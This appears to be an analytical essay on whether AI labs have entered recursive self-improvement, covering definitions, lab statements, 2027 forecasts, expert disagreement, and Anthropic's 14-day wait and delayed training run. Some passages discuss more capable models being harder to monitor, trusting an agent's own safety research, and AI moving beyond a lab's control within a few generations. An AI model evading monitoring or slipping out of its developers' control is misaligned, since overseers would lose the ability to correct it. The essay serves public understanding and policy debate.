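Some people count any use of AI to improve AI as recursive self-improvement (RSI). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026) that a kind of RSI had been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time would qualify under this definition. Google co-founder Sergey Brin seems to use the term in a similar way. According to *2027*, a post on the personal blog The Random Archivist, he said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models.

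Anthropic considers a lab to be in such a loop only if its AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet." The other labs covered here haven't claimed to have such a system either. In March, Elon Musk said that each of xAI's Grok models was built by the one before it, but that the process wasn't fully automated. He expected full automation by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

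Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei describing a broad spectrum. It runs from models writing code for filtering data to what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which each model builds the next without any human intervention or understanding.

Even a spectrum of autonomy leaves out speed. A lab whose agents did everything themselves would meet Anthropic's definition even if each model took a year to build and was hardly better at research than the last, so that progress never exploded. If people approved every experiment, a lab would fail the definition even if its progress was exploding, with each new model halving the time needed to build the next. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, would say the process had begun in earnest once both people were increasingly out of the loop and progress was speeding up in a way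 likely to continue.

Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another goal that AI companies have defined in several ways.

The labs entered the loop years ago if any use of AI counts, but they aren't in it yet if the system has to work without people. Being in a loop in the first sense implies little about the future, since engineers have long used computers to design faster computers. Neither definition settles whether a loop that still includes people can keep accelerating.

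### What Anthropic and OpenAI expect

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls because models never acquire good research judgment, or because chips and electricity run short. In another, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the available computing power determines the pace.

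Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for the future in which people still set the direction. It considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept rising along the same kind of curve. But Anthropic acknowledges that growth can look exponential until shortly before it levels off, so the steady rise is weaker evidence against a stall than it seems.

The company also considers the objection that people still do the part that matters most, choosing what to work on. It replies that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to do this well, because each person could direct far more work. But a gain of this kind has a ceiling. Suppose direction-setting used to take 5% of the time a project needed, and agents do the other 95% instantly. By Amdahl's law, the project goes at most 20 times faster:

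1 / 0.05 = 20

A twentyfold acceleration would transform the field. To go beyond it, agents would also have to make direction-setting faster, or do it themselves.

OpenAI reported in September that it was making progress toward recursive self-improvement and that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" its research. It also said that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as fast as its output of code and experiments, because AI research has many bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

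OpenAI doesn't know how to complete the loop safely. It says it shouldn't necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, but it sees a reason to continue because an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. But people would need to trust the agent's safety work before the agent had helped make such systems trustworthy. OpenAI also warns that safety may not keep pace with capabilities and that more capable models can be harder to monitor. It wants the law to require labs to publicly track their progress toward self-improvement.

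### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the group's forecasts much earlier. Unless labs deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

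They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

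| Method | Predicted arrival |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only results that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

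The straight-line method is the most persuasive because it gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes that AI won't speed up research any further. But that date depends on how the forecasters measure research taste and how much of it they think a superhuman researcher needs.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use Anthropic data, including its staff polls and automation index, which don't measure overall progress well.

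The February date is especially uncertain. Before METR's report, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%. After the report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the few simulated futures in which it did. But METR's measurement is imprecise as well as surprising, so the measurement may be wrong, not just the model. At the low end of METR's range, AI sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of only about 1.24. In one version of the calculation, the forecasters assume that the factor was already 1.2 in May. If both figures are right, the speedup hardly grew in six months.

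Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would undermine their main conclusions. They tried to work out why their earlier model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm answer.

Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should have shortened but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He notes that small differences in how quickly an exponential process accelerates can greatly change the predicted dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who focus on extreme risks think disaster is more likely a few years away than a few months. One sceptic complained that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR is far more worried, but she too called for much more concrete evidence.

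Naam objects that forecasts like these rely on benchmarks, while in real work agents succeed only at much shorter tasks. His evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so Naam and the forecasters could both be right about the labs they have data for. Agents might also be speeding up research a great deal by doing many short tasks. Anthropic could test this by publishing its agents' success rates by length of task, as OpenAI does.

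### Why experts read the same data differently

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. In their report of January 2026, Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation might unfold:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more research, and the faster progress soon removes each remaining bottleneck.
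- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more and more research, but the results aren't good enough to keep improving capabilities, which level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI never learns to do certain essential tasks, so people continue to limit the pace.
- **Expanding pie:** People keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central.

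The early stages of all four can look alike. At Anthropic, agents wrote so much code that human review became a bottleneck, and the company then gave some of the review to Claude. Someone who expects an explosion would expect the next bottleneck to be removed too, while someone who expects the pie to expand would point out that engineers now decide which files are safe to leave to the automated reviewer, a task that hardly existed before.

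Toner and colleagues found that each side can explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could call it a sign of limited intelligence, while others could blame poor software tools that would soon improve. When agents automate more tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so the agents will only reach the next obstacle sooner. Similarly, METR found no serious bottlenecks at Anthropic for the coming year, which may mean that there are none or that they have not begun to matter yet.

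The workshop took place before most of the evidence in the other sections existed, so some participants may have changed their minds. But the workshop's explanation fits the exchange in the Los Angeles Times. Thickstun said that earlier attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems, including experiments by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replied that the companies were now much closer to such leaps. He cited Anthropic's charts, which show AI doing a growing share of the research. The charts show rapid change, but AI can do a larger share of the work without making a creative leap.

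Toner and colleagues suggest tracking two things that could favour one camp. The first is whether researchers keep moving into new kinds of work that agents can't do. The second is how long AI takes to progress from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing them, and finally to setting strategy. An explosion would be more plausible if each step came faster than the last, but clear data on the final step might appear only shortly before full automation.

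### How far the effects would spread

A loop could speed up research inside a lab without changing the outside world as quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take automated AI research seriously, but expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They don't assume that progress in the labs will slow down. A hospital with a much better model would still have to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

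Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It says that no amount of intelligence can remove the wait to learn a drug's effects over decades of use, and that bottlenecks will determine how fast the change feels to most people.

The strongest reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that doing harm with AI may take less cooperation than doing good. In its first weeks in an Anthropic security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could repair them. The slow repairs support Kapoor and colleagues, but an attacker with a similar model wouldn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

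Experts at the workshop also disagreed about how easily skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. An AI that learns a new task from a few examples could spread quickly, while one that needs large amounts of data from each field, or years of physical experiments, would leave governments more time to respond.

### Whether the labs gain from the claim

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" as part of a strategy of regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit one's own company). Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". They may well be sincere and still benefit from what they believe.

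Anthropic now also has shareholders to impress. It listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and announced on November 30 that it had delayed training its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, among the risks to investors. After the listing, the company presented the delay as leadership on safety. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the announcement caused.

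Labs' commercial motive to exaggerate self-improvement is a good reason to discount vague statements by executives, but a weaker reason to doubt METR's estimate, which was higher than METR's own team had expected. Labs can also gain by playing down self-improvement. In METR's view, Anthropic's public risk report understated an acceleration that had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

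### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

The wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* explains. It doesn't slow the training of the new model, and older models can continue their research in the meantime.

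The 14-day wait would matter more if the loop sped up. If a lab needs 90 days to get from one frontier model to the next, the wait makes the cycle at most 16% longer. If agents cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would make it up to 47% longer. Once improvements depend on each new model helping to build the next, no cycle could take less than 14 days.

Häggström calls the wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI took six more generations to get beyond Anthropic's control, the waits would add only 84 days, even if no research progress happened during them.

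Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, applied to every small improvement in a model, would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones.

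The rule may also be hard to enforce. An agent that finds bugs in training software could make a model safer and speed up its training, and Anthropic decides which kind of work this is. Outsiders may see some of how it decides, because Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The rule doesn't bind Anthropic's competitors.

### The delayed training run

Anthropic's other decision affects a different step in the loop, the training of the next model. The company postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

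Lifland reports that, according to the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic makes up most of that time because it didn't stop its research. Its staff and agents can keep improving their methods on smaller models, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than one started in November.

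StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over competitors while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate of two to three days is uncertain because the group is still trying to explain why its model failed to predict the acceleration that METR reported.
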